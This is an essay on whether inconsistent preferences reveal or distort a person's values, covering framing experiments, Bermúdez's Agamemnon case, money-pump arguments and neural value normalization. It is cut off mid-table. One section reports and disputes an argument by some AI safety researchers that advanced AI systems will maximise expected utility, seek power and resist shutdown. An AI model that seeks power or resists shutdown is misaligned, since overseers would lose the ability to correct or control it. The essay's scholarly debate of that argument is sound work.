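The classic evidence comes from experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later got the same result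 from gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Tversky and Kahneman cite that study, and a 1979 one by economists David Grether and Charles Plott, as evidence that real money does not make people follow the rules of rational choice.

If a person had a stored value for each bet, both choosing and pricing should reveal it, apart from random errors. Such errors would go in both directions, but these reversals mostly go in one. This is probably because people naming a price start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and don't adjust down far enough. Tversky and Kahneman call this a severe anchoring bias in the pricing of gambles. On that view, the choices are right and the prices are wrong, and we can correct the prices without changing the person's values.

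That view treats choice as the true measure of preference, but choosing could have a bias of its own, for instance towards whichever bet is more likely to win. A person may have stable attitudes to money and risk and still build different answers from them depending on the question. In that case, neither answer is more her real preference than the other.

Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that people's reasons can also be made up afterwards. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants spotted 13% of these switches immediately, and about 26% at most when suspicions mentioned later were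 included. Many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some pointed to features that only that face had.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did something similar with moral attitudes in 2012. They gave 160 volunteers a questionnaire about moral principles or current moral issues, and secretly reversed two of the statements after people had rated them, so that the ratings expressed the opposite opinion. Of the volunteers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

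These results are better evidence about reasons than about preferences. Someone may really have found the first face more attractive, then forgotten it or trusted the photograph in her hand. A volunteer may have had a stable opinion and assumed she had misread the question earlier. But if people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, their explanations may form only when someone asks for them, so asking people why is a risky way to decide which of two inconsistent preferences to keep.

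### Agamemnon's two preferences

The people discussed so far would probably be embarrassed to learn that the wording had changed their answers. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks that some people can know this about themselves and be right not to change. According to Ivanković's (2022) review of his book *Frame It Again*, Bermúdez accepts the usual verdict on simple cases, which is that someone who learns that "25% lean" and "75% fat" describe the same beef, and still prefers one to the other, is irrational.

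His main example of a harder case is from a play by Aeschylus. The Greek fleet cannot sail for Troy because there is no wind, and a prophet tells Agamemnon, its commander, that the goddess Artemis will let it leave only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People form preferences between outcomes under some description, or "frame", and not between bare outcomes.
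2. Different frames bring out different reasons. "Following Artemis's will" brings out Agamemnon's duties as a commander, and "murdering his daughter" brings out his duties as a father.
3. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.
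4. In a situation this complicated, a rational person takes account of all the reasons. If Agamemnon used only one frame, he would miss something important.
5. Some reasons lose their force when a person steps back from the frame that brings them out, so he cannot always combine them into a single verdict that is independent of any frame.
6. Agamemnon's preferences come from a rational way of thinking about his situation, so they can be rational too.

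Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. If we count the two frames as separate items, the preferences form a ranking, with following Artemis first, failing the fleet second and murdering Iphigenia last. They form a circle only when we add that the first and last items are the same act. Bermúdez also requires that the frames neither contradict each other nor rest on false beliefs.

### Are they really preferences?

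Some published replies support or extend Bermúdez's argument. Several others accept that Agamemnon is torn but deny that he has two conflicting preferences. Weisel and Zultan, in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* (2022), think Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. The sacrifice has one aspect that Agamemnon wants and another that horrifies him. Similarly, the renter likes the large flat's size and dislikes its commute, but nobody concludes from this that she both prefers the flat and doesn't.

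Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, reads the two preferences as true "other things being equal". A person who prefers coffee to tea can consistently take tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Likewise, Agamemnon can generally prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter and still conclude that this time, all things considered, he should sacrifice her. That conclusion does not depend on how he describes the act.

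Both replies show how Agamemnon could be consistent, but only if he has some way of weighing his daughter against his fleet. Lau assumes the result of that weighing, that the sacrifice is rational for him. If Agamemnon has no such weighing, he can hold both general preferences and still have no ranking of the acts he must choose between.

Sher and McKenzie also discuss the other assumption behind description invariance, that rational preferences are complete. They distinguish two ways in which preferences can be incomplete. A person's values may be imprecise, as when a mug is worth somewhere between $5 and $10 to her but there is no exact price at which she is indifferent. Or her values may conflict. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's pupil, who had to choose between looking after his mother and going to fight the Nazis. He accepted his duties as a son and as a citizen, but no further principle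 that settled which came first. If one description of his situation led him to stay and another led him to go, his choice would depend on the frame, but he would never have chosen an option that was worse by his own values.

Pettigrew, in *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022), also thinks it is wrong to attribute quasi-cyclical preferences to Agamemnon, and offers two alternative descriptions. If Agamemnon's preferences record which act is better by his own standards, neither act is better overall. If they summarise what he is disposed to do, he moves from one consistent set of preferences to another as his attention shifts.

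Guala argues in *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations* (2022) that Agamemnon has not yet formed a preference. Agamemnon's reasons, desires and emotions conflict, and he still has to weigh them coherently to form a rational preference. Ivanković notes that Bermúdez's characters are mostly undecided, and similarly wonders whether they have only "quasi-preferences", considerations that have not yet moved anyone to act.

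In *Frames and rationality* (2022), a reply to his critics, Bermúdez agrees with Guala that reasons, desires and emotions depend on frames, but denies that a person can always combine them into one overall preference that does not depend on them. When people step back from a frame to weigh its reasons neutrally, those reasons lose some of their force, so the weighing leaves something out. A rational person may therefore have more than one ranking, each taking in as much as can be considered together. Bermúdez also insists that preferences are psychological states and not just patterns in what people do. Elsewhere he points to regret as a sign that the losing preference is still there. Shakespeare's Macbeth kills King Duncan to take his throne, but his remorse suggests that he still prefers to honor his duty to the king.

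Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, objects that Macbeth's remorse could equally show that he has changed his mind, or that he had a contrary desire all along. Even if some reasons move us only within a frame, it doesn't follow that preferences have frames, because those reasons might just be unable to affect our preferences once we look at the outcome directly.

Dohrn's main objection is that quasi-cyclical preferences might be rational as a response to a complicated situation, but cannot be rational as a guide to what to do. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean must either give himself up, to save a man who faces punishment for Valjean's old offences, or stay hidden and go on supporting a town that depends on him. He spends a night describing the choice to himself in different ways. Dohrn agrees that this is a rational way to prepare for a decision.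 But if Valjean ends the night with quasi-cyclical preferences, then whatever he does, he prefers something else under some frame. Bermúdez gives the same reason for calling ordinary circular preferences irrational.

This seems right, and it counts against calling the two attitudes preferences in the total sense of "better, everything considered". They look more like what Hausman calls partial comparisons, since the sacrifice is better as obedience and worse as fatherhood. But Agamemnon still needs a ranking before he can act rationally, whether or not we call the attitudes preferences. Dohrn's argument shows that he needs one, but not that Agamemnon's values already contain it. Bermúdez uses different terms from Sher and McKenzie, but they agree that a person can see every reason clearly and still have nothing that determines how to combine them.

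### Which framing effects can go

Some framing effects come from misreading. A student may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, a shopper may not notice that 25% lean means 75% fat, and most people given Tversky and Kahneman's two money decisions did not add them up. A complete description or a worked-out sum removes these effects without any loss, and people recognise the corrected answer as what they wanted all along.

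Other framing effects come from inference, as when a patient learns something from her surgeon's choice of words. Her values are already coherent, and the way to make her answers agree is to give her the missing information. Training her to ignore wording instead would be a mistake, because when a surgeon tells her nothing else, his wording may be the best evidence she has.

When preferences are incoherent because of an unresolved conflict of values, making them consistent involves some loss. Agamemnon could put his preferences in order by never again thinking of the sacrifice as murder, but only by ceasing to respond to something he cares about. He could instead keep both frames in view and decide how much his daughter counts against his fleet. He would lose less that way, but the ranking would be new, and he could have made a different one from the same values.

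The disease problem is harder to classify. Misreading explains some of the effect, and inference may explain some more, but part of it remains when the descriptions are complete. Żuradzki (2022) argues in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* that there may be good moral reasons for the shift even in many of the classic experiments. Perhaps hearing about survivors makes people want to be sure of saving someone, while hearing about deaths makes them reluctant to condemn 400 people for certain. A student who felt both would be in a milder version of Agamemnon's position, though unlike him she would probably want to give the same answer both times.

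Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the modern theory of rational choice requires such a person to make her preferences consistent but "offers no guidance on how to do so". They suggested that she ask how she will feel about each outcome once it happens. This works fairly well for one of their smaller puzzles. Of the people who imagined losing a $10 note on the way to the theatre, 88% would still pay $10 for a ticket, but only 46% of those who imagined losing a $10 ticket would buy another. The loss is $10 either way, and the play will be just as good. But Tversky and Kahneman add that the frame sometimes changes the experience too, so her answer can depend on the frame, which is the problem the question was meant to solve. And when 600 other people's lives are at stake, how the student will feel afterwards is a weak reason to choose either programme.

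## What money pumps show about a person's values

The best-known argument that people ought to make their preferences consistent is the money pump. It first appeared in a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In their example, Mr S. prefers a full professorship to a better-paid associate post, the associate post to an even better-paid assistant post, and the assistant post to the full professorship. His department head charges him $25 for each move to a post he prefers, and he always prefers another post to the one he has.

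### Three cents for the same coffee

The coffee drinker in Gustafsson's example prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose she starts with one lump and would pay a few cents to satisfy each preference.

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One lump | Three lumps | 1 cent |
| 2 | Three lumps | Two lumps | 2 cents |
| 3 | Two lumps | One lump | 3 cents |

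She now has the coffee she started with and three cents less. To get from there to the conclusion that her preferences are irrational, we need several premises:

1. Her preferences permit each trade. If she strictly prefers one cup to another, there is some amount, however small, that she would pay for the better one.
2. She knows from the start which trades are coming. Otherwise we could blame her ignorance.
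3. The loss is a loss by her own standards. She would rather have the one-lump coffee and the three cents than the coffee alone.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. Whether a person is rational does not depend on whom she happens to meet.

If all five are true, the fault lies in her preferences and not in her circumstances.

The fifth premise answers the objection that nobody goes around offering such trades. The philosopher David Lewis gave the same answer about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. He agreed that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", but thought that anyone who would accept such bets must hold two contradictory opinions about what the same transaction is worth. On this view, the lost money is only a symptom of that contradiction.

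### Seeing the trades coming

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns that the simple pump has a serious flaw. A drinker who knows that all three trades are coming can reason backwards from the last one (backward induction). She would accept the third trade, so if she accepts the second, she will end up with one lump and have spent three cents. If she stops after the first, she will have three lumps and have spent only one cent. She prefers three lumps to one, so she stops there. She has paid a cent for a cup she prefers to her original one, and nobody has exploited her.

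In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The drinker again starts with one lump. The seller makes up to three offers, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay one cent and keep the one-lump coffee.
2. Swap it for two lumps, free of charge.
3. Swap it for three lumps, free of charge.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps her coffee and her cent. But she knows that she would accept the third, because she prefers three lumps to one. So the second offer is in effect a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between one lump for a cent and two lumps for nothing. She prefers one lump to two by more than a cent, so this time her foresight leads her to pay for something she could have kept for free.

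Earlier pumps of this kind depended on the assumption that a person would keep trusting herself to be rational even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz removed that assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). In their Upfront Money Pump, every choice reached by backward induction ends the dealing, so we only have to assume that the drinker is rational, and trusts herself to be, as long as she has not yet chosen irrationally. By adding more offers at the start, the seller can raise the drinker's loss to over a million dollars, provided that the drinker's preferences among the cups do not change as she gets poorer.

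Gustafsson accepts that paying the cent is sensible, given what she knows about her later choices. He faults the circle in her preferences, because without it she would not need to pay to protect herself from those choices.

### Choosing from all three at once

Gustafsson (2013) tried to make the argument without the series of trades. Suppose Mr S. chooses once from all three posts. Whichever he takes, he prefers another, so his preferences cannot lead him to a choice he is satisfied with. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) objects that we know only how Mr S. compares the posts two at a time, which does not tell us how he compares them when all three are available.

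Levy takes from John Broome the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would look cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, since that looks cultured and not cowardly.

The obvious reply is that Maurice's preferences are not circular, because staying at home like a coward is a different option from simply staying at home. Levy accepts that this reply is not available to some people, who must treat an option the same way whichever alternative they pass up for it. But he argues that even they may see the option differently when they pass up both alternatives at once. This step is less convincing. If it makes no difference to the coffee drinker whether she takes three lumps instead of one or instead of two,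 it is hard to see why passing up both should matter to her.

Still, people sometimes have a separate rule for larger sets. The ice-cream eater, for example, takes pistachio from a set of three although he prefers double chocolate to it. Adrian Piper also rejects the single-choice version, arguing in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that a money pump needs a series of choices over time. Neither objection seriously weakens the Upfront Money Pump, where the drinker compares only two outcomes at a time.

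### The egg and the album

Money pumps against preferential gaps are more controversial. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg.

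This test assumes that her preferences are transitive. If we insisted that she is indifferent between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg with a dollar, she would violate transitivity, because she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) points out that the example doesn't show whether to give up completeness or transitivity unless we already have a reason to keep one of them. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, add that such examples need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if her preferences are complete.

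Now suppose she owns the egg, and a dealer offers to swap it for the album. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. The dealer then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar either, so she may accept again. She would then have the egg minus a dollar, when she could have kept the egg and the dollar, which she prefers. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would refuse the second swap, because she would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar.

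However, she doesn't have to lose the dollar, because she could refuse either swap without going against any preference. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump that leaves her no choice. He argues that accepting both swaps is irrational, so accepting at least one of them must be. The second swap isn't irrational, because by then the original egg is gone and she doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. The first must therefore be irrational, and since on his view her later choices can't change whether it is rational, she should never accept it. From this he derives a rule of precaution that an agent should not pass up an option if going on could leave her with something worse than it and could not leave her with anything better.

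He then uses the rule against her. The dealer makes up to four offers, and again the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | What she has if she accepts | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 | Accept. Going on could leave her with the egg minus $2, and with nothing she prefers to the egg minus $1. |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 | Either. If she refuses, she will end up with the album. |
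| 3 | The album | Accept. Going on could leave her with the album minus $1, and with nothing she prefers to the album. |
| 4 | The album, minus $1 | Either. If she refuses, she keeps the egg. |

She pays a dollar to keep an egg that she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

The rule of precaution is the weak point. One commenter on Thornley's post imagines someone with no preference between apples and bananas. Under the rule, she has to take a banana now if continuing would get her either an apple or a slightly worse banana, however unlikely the worse banana is. If she were indifferent between the fruits, that risk would be a good tiebreaker. But there is no tie when she can't compare them, so it is unclear why a tiny risk should decide her choice. She also controls that risk, since she can decline the worse banana.

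### A policy instead of a new preference

Thornley proposes preventing the loss with a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. A woman who follows this policy and has swapped her egg for the album will refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Refusing doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

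He also offers a proof that the policy never requires anyone to act against a preference. The proof assumes that the person's strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can use backward induction. Suppose she can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. She will go on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. Suppose the policy then made her act against a preference by ruling out Y and leaving her with Z, although she prefers Y to Z. The policy rules out Y only if she prefers X to Y, so by transitivity she also prefers X to Z. But then both Y and Z are worse than X, and she would not have gone on.

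The proof is valid and extends to any finite number of options. If the policy permits an option, it must also permit any option she prefers to it. By repeatedly moving to an option she prefers, she eventually reaches a permitted one to which she prefers nothing.

The policy can protect people with circular strict preferences as well as people with gaps in their preferences, but only those with gaps can follow it without acting against their preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker has circular preferences and follows the policy in the Upfront Money Pump. Once she has refused two lumps, she can't accept three, because she likes three less than two. She keeps her original coffee and her cent, but she has to refuse three lumps even though she prefers them to the one lump she has.

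The other assumptions matter too. A commenter pointed out that the policy can lead to bad choices when the outcome of a gamble becomes known between one choice and the next. Suppose she chooses a lottery ticket with a good chance of winning $100 over $10, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers her $9 for the worthless ticket, she can't accept under the policy, because she has already turned down $10. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

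The policy also applies only to options she has already turned down. At the first of Gustafsson's four offers she hasn't turned anything down yet, so the policy does not forbid her to pay the dollar. To avoid paying, she also has to look ahead and see that she can end up with the egg for free by refusing every offer. She has to look ahead, too, when a dealer will swap her egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. The policy allows her to make both swaps, but it also allows her to keep the egg at the start and miss the free dollar. She can easily fix this by ruling out, before she begins, any plan whose result she likes less than that of another available plan, and then carrying out one of the remaining plans.

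*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that a choice should depend only on the options that are still open. On that view, the egg she gave up is a sunk cost that should not affect what she does next. That is a good rule for someone whose preferences settle the choice. When they don't, she has to choose in some other way, and she loses nothing she cares about by sticking to her plan. *Choices without preferences* (2025) makes a related suggestion in psychology. It analyses how someone with incomplete preferences could choose rationally, and uses this to explain several habits that psychologists have usually treated as anomalies, including staying with the status quo and honouring sunk costs.

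Under this policy, if she once turns down the album to keep the egg, she must from then on act as if she preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar. As she turns down more options, her choices increasingly look like those of someone with complete preferences. But two people with the same attitudes would develop different apparent rankings if dealers made them offers in a different order, so anyone who inferred their values from those rankings would partly be measuring the order of the offers.

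Gustafsson continues to defend completeness, as in *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* (2025). But he acknowledged in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete. The argument still works if a person's preferences are complete but it is indeterminate what they are.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

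Thornley mainly criticises an argument made by some AI safety researchers. They have claimed that mathematical theorems prove that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. A dominated strategy is one that leaves the agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another strategy it could have followed. The researchers conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, and often add that such systems will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

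Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences fit expected utility but has nothing to do with losses. The same is true of similar theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain a person's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The closest is the complete class theorem, which proves that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later stated the missing claim more precisely and proved that it is false in general.

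Many commenters objected to Thornley's title because the theorems he discusses are plainly about coherence in some sense. He replied that people may use the word as they like, but that none of them supports the claim about dominated strategies, and he seems to be right about the theorems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Thornley criticises, raised a more substantial objection. He said that whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he did not expect the agent to object. Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would object. Yudkowsky then pointed out that passing up free money is also a way of being dominated, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Another commenter replied that someone who cannot compare an apple with a banana would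 still happily swap the apple for a banana and $10,000. This is fair, because a lack of preference that persists when a dollar is added to one option need not persist when a large sum is added.

Others doubted that an advanced agent would have such gaps in its preferences, since it could think harder about whether it valued the egg or the album more. But thinking harder helps only if there is an answer to find or the agent is willing to make one up. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues against complete preferences in AI systems.

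Some arguments about completeness don't use money pumps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) discusses the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. It proves that if a person's preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, they cannot satisfy both this principle and independence, and it suggests giving up independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses the same principle to argue against such gaps.

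### Which preference should she change?

Even if we accept every premise of the Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker can't tell from it which of her three preferences to change, because reversing any one of them would stop the loss.

| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking, from best to worst | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Three lumps over one | One, two, three | One lump, free |
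| Two lumps over three | Three, one, two | Three lumps, free |
| One lump over two | Two, three, one | Two lumps, free |

Each change leads to a different cup of coffee, and the pump gives her no reason to favour one over another. She could also stop the loss by no longer caring how much sugar she has. If she has already decided that her health matters more to her than sweetness, that decision gives her a reason to reverse her preference for three lumps over one, and her incoherence is separable from her values. But the decision is one of her attitudes, and the pump would be exactly the same without it.

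A person sometimes has to give up something she cares about to be invulnerable to money pumps. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider people who dislike relying on chances they know little about. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed and a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. A woman would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. Before she sees either result, a friend will tell her whether the two "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

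If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on red does, and a bet on tails wins exactly when a bet on black does, so she no longer has a reason to prefer heads to red or tails to black. If they do not match, heads wins exactly when black does, and tails wins exactly when red does. Preferring heads to red would then mean preferring black to tails, so she can't keep both of her original preferences. She therefore knows in advance that she will lose at least one of them whatever the friend says. Elga and Gustafsson show that anyone in this position is vulnerable to a money pump. She could protect herself by treating the coin and the urn alike, but if she really values knowing the odds when a lot is at stake, that would be a change in her values as well as a correction.

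In *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less*, Katja Grace considers someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. A trader can buy her apple for $1 and sell it back for $2, leaving her a dollar poorer. But these two indifferences together imply that she is also indifferent between $1 and $2, so by her own preferences she has lost nothing. Grace suspects that a single inconsistency like this may leave a person implicitly indifferent between almost everything. If so, that person could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

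This objection challenges the premise that the loss counts by the person's own standards. One reply to Grace compared the situation to markets, where prices become more consistent because traders look for differences to exploit. That may explain why incoherence tends to disappear, but it doesn't give the person being exploited a reason to prefer coherence. Another reply was that people can contain an inconsistency by refusing certain trades, such as selling something sacred.

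A better answer is that people don't give all their preferences equal weight. Almost anyone who noticed the problem with the apples would keep her preference for more money and reconsider what an apple is worth to her, rather than conclude that $1 is as good as $2. So she has a reason to become more coherent, but it comes from her greater confidence in one preference than in the others. Someone who cared more about her circular preferences than about a few cents could reasonably keep them and regard the payments as the price of getting what she wants each time.

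One of Thornley's commenters observed that a person who revises her preferences to satisfy an axiom may have to give up some of what she cares about, which can be worse than occasionally losing money. The coffee drinker may find it easiest to avoid people who offer her strange series of trades. Avoiding such people would not be enough for someone like Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts money for one imperceptible increase in pain after another until he is in agony. But he could decide in advance where to stop and keep to that decision.

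## How the brain computes value, and where inconsistency enters

The coffee drinker can't tell from the money pump which of her three preferences to reverse, but she might be able to tell from how her brain computes value. If it stores one value for each cup, and errors arise when she turns those values into choices, the stored values would determine which preference was the mistake. Her incoherence would then be separable from her values. But if her brain computes a new value for every comparison, there may be no stored ranking for her choices to depart from.

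### A signal that follows value

Some neurons fire faster when an option is worth more to the chooser. Glimcher reviews two decades of this work in *Efficiently irrational* (2022). In 2004, researchers showed that the firing of certain neurons in the parietal cortex closely followed an option's expected utility, not the probability of choosing it. In people, brain scans show a value signal in two brain regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Some researchers had expected to find separate impulsive and patient systems, each with its own values, but according to Glimcher, searches for them have repeatedly found a single signal. He calls it a common currency, a single scale on which the brain can compare a sandwich now with money next month.

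A brain signal that rises with an option's value could reflect attention, eagerness or the result of a comparison, rather than a stored value used to make the comparison. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that an animal could learn what to do without computing a value for each option. The signal also changes with the alternatives, which a fixed stored value would not do. In *Reward-value based gain control*, Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011) recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' parietal cortex that helps to direct eye movements, and found that how strongly a neuron responded to one target depended on the value of the other targets.

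Whatever this signal is, consistent choice seems to depend on one of the areas that carry it, the ventromedial frontal lobe. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked 21 people with frontal-lobe damage and 19 healthy people to choose between two things at a time. People with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more often than the healthy group, but people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did not. In 2011 Nathalie Camille, Fellows and others used a stricter test from economics. Someone fails it if, for instance, she picks one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, and later, at different prices, picks the second when the first would have cost less. People with ventromedial damage failed more often.

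So at least some of the brain processes involved in valuing make people more consistent, which is some evidence against the view that valuing is incoherent by nature. But the experiments do not show what the patients had lost. Their values may have become weaker or less stable, or they may have had the same values but more trouble comparing them.

### Dividing by the alternatives

Louie, Grattan and Glimcher explained their monkeys' neurons by divisive normalization, in which the brain divides the signal for one option by a sum over all the options present. If the options are worth v₁, v₂ and so on, the signal for option i in the simplest version is

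sᵢ = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Fuller versions of the formula add a constant to the denominator and give the alternatives different weights. Neurons in the visual system do something similar with brightness.

The usual explanation is that neurons have a limited range. A neuron can fire only so fast, and every impulse uses energy. If one fixed scale had to cover everything from a coffee to a house, a $2 coffee and a $3 coffee would produce almost the same signal. Dividing by the alternatives spreads the range over the options on offer. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) quotes the vision scientists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger on the benefit of being able to tell "one dollar from two dollars and one million dollars from two million dollars".

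The drawback appears when there is a third option. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 8, and the third is worth either 0 or 7. Suppose each signal also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Value of third option | Signal for the 10 | Signal for the 8 | Gap | How often noise puts the 8 ahead of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/18 = 0.56 | 8/18 = 0.44 | 0.11 | 22% |
| 7 | 10/25 = 0.40 | 8/25 = 0.32 | 0.08 | 29% |

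A better third option brings the values of the first two closer together, so the same amount of noise causes more mistakes. But it never reverses their order, because dividing two numbers by the same positive sum can't change which is larger. A person whose brain worked like this would choose the 10 over the 8 every time if there were no noise, and more often than not if there were, whatever else was on offer. Anyone who watched her for long enough could work out her ranking, so this incoherence can be separated from her values.

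Glimcher distinguishes random inconsistency, which comes from values that fluctuate from moment to moment, from structured inconsistency, which depends on the context. In his example of structured inconsistency, someone prefers a sure $3 to a 50% chance of $10 when a 50% chance of $3 is also available, but has the opposite preference when that third option is absent. He thinks normalization and noise together can account for many inconsistencies of both kinds. However, a shared denominator with equal noise could not explain the $3 and $10 example, because it could make the person's preference less reliable but could not reverse it.

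### Does a third option make people choose worse?

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher tested the prediction on people and monkeys in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* (2013). The people first bid for snack foods, which showed how much they valued each one, and then chose from three snacks at a time. When the least valuable of the three was worth more, they were less likely to choose the best snack over the second best. The monkeys showed a similar effect.

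A year later another team reported the opposite, that a more valuable third option made people choose better. Gluth and colleagues (2018) used that team's task to investigate the disagreement. People had about a second and a half to pick the better of two gambles. On half of the trials a third gamble also appeared, and after a tenth of a second the screen marked it as unavailable. In four experiments with 147 people, *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* found no benefit from a valuable third gamble, which instead made choices less accurate. Normalization predicts this result, but the researchers attributed it to attention. People look at valuable things, even ones they can't have, and while looking at the third gamble they aren't comparing the other two.

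In 2020 the same group ran another experiment with snack foods. Louie gave them his original materials and approved their plan, which they preregistered. They found no effect of the third snack on accuracy in this experiment or in a second one that tracked eye movements, although its value did affect how people looked at it. Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied that divisive normalization does influence such choices. Part of the dispute was over how to fit the model, because the theory assumes that the parameter for the strength of normalization is zero or positive. If the fitting procedure rules out negative values, chance variation between people will make the average positive even when the true effect is zero. Gluth and his co-authors refitted the model with negative values allowed, and in the eye-tracking experiment very few participants had a positive value. Summerfield and Dumbalska (2020),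 commenting on the new data, thought the question remained open.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) found both helpful and harmful effects in data from several laboratories. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) found that stimulating part of the parietal cortex disrupted the harmful effect. This is some of the better evidence for normalization, because Louie and his co-authors had recorded monkeys' neurons in the same region. But *Valuations of target items are drawn towards unavailable decoy items due to prior expectations* (2024) found in two experiments that valuable items nearby made a target seem more valuable rather than less. The effect appeared only in the fastest decisions, as if people began with a guess based on the surroundings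 and corrected it when they took longer.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a third option adds to the effect of noise, draws the coffee drinker's eyes away or biases her first guess. The answer matters less to her, because in each case the third option disturbs her comparison of the other two without changing their order. She could recover that order by looking carefully and taking her time.

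### Values learned in one group and used in another

The argument that normalization preserves the order of options applies when the brain scales them together. If the brain scales them in separate groups, stores the results and compares them later, the order can change.

Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, used this to compare divisive normalization with a rival, range normalization. Under the range rule, the brain scores a reward R by its position between the worst and best rewards in the group:

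s = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Fifty people learned what ten symbols paid by choosing among them repeatedly in four fixed groups. After each choice, they saw what every symbol in the group would have paid. They then chose between the two symbols in every possible pair, without feedback. The table gives the average payoffs and the scores that each rule produces.

| Group | Average payoffs | Divisive scores | Range scores |
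|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pair | 50, 14 | 0.78, 0.22 | 1, 0 |
| Narrow trio | 50, 32, 14 | 0.52, 0.33, 0.15 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Wide pair | 86, 14 | 0.86, 0.14 | 1, 0 |
| Wide trio | 86, 50, 14 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.09 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

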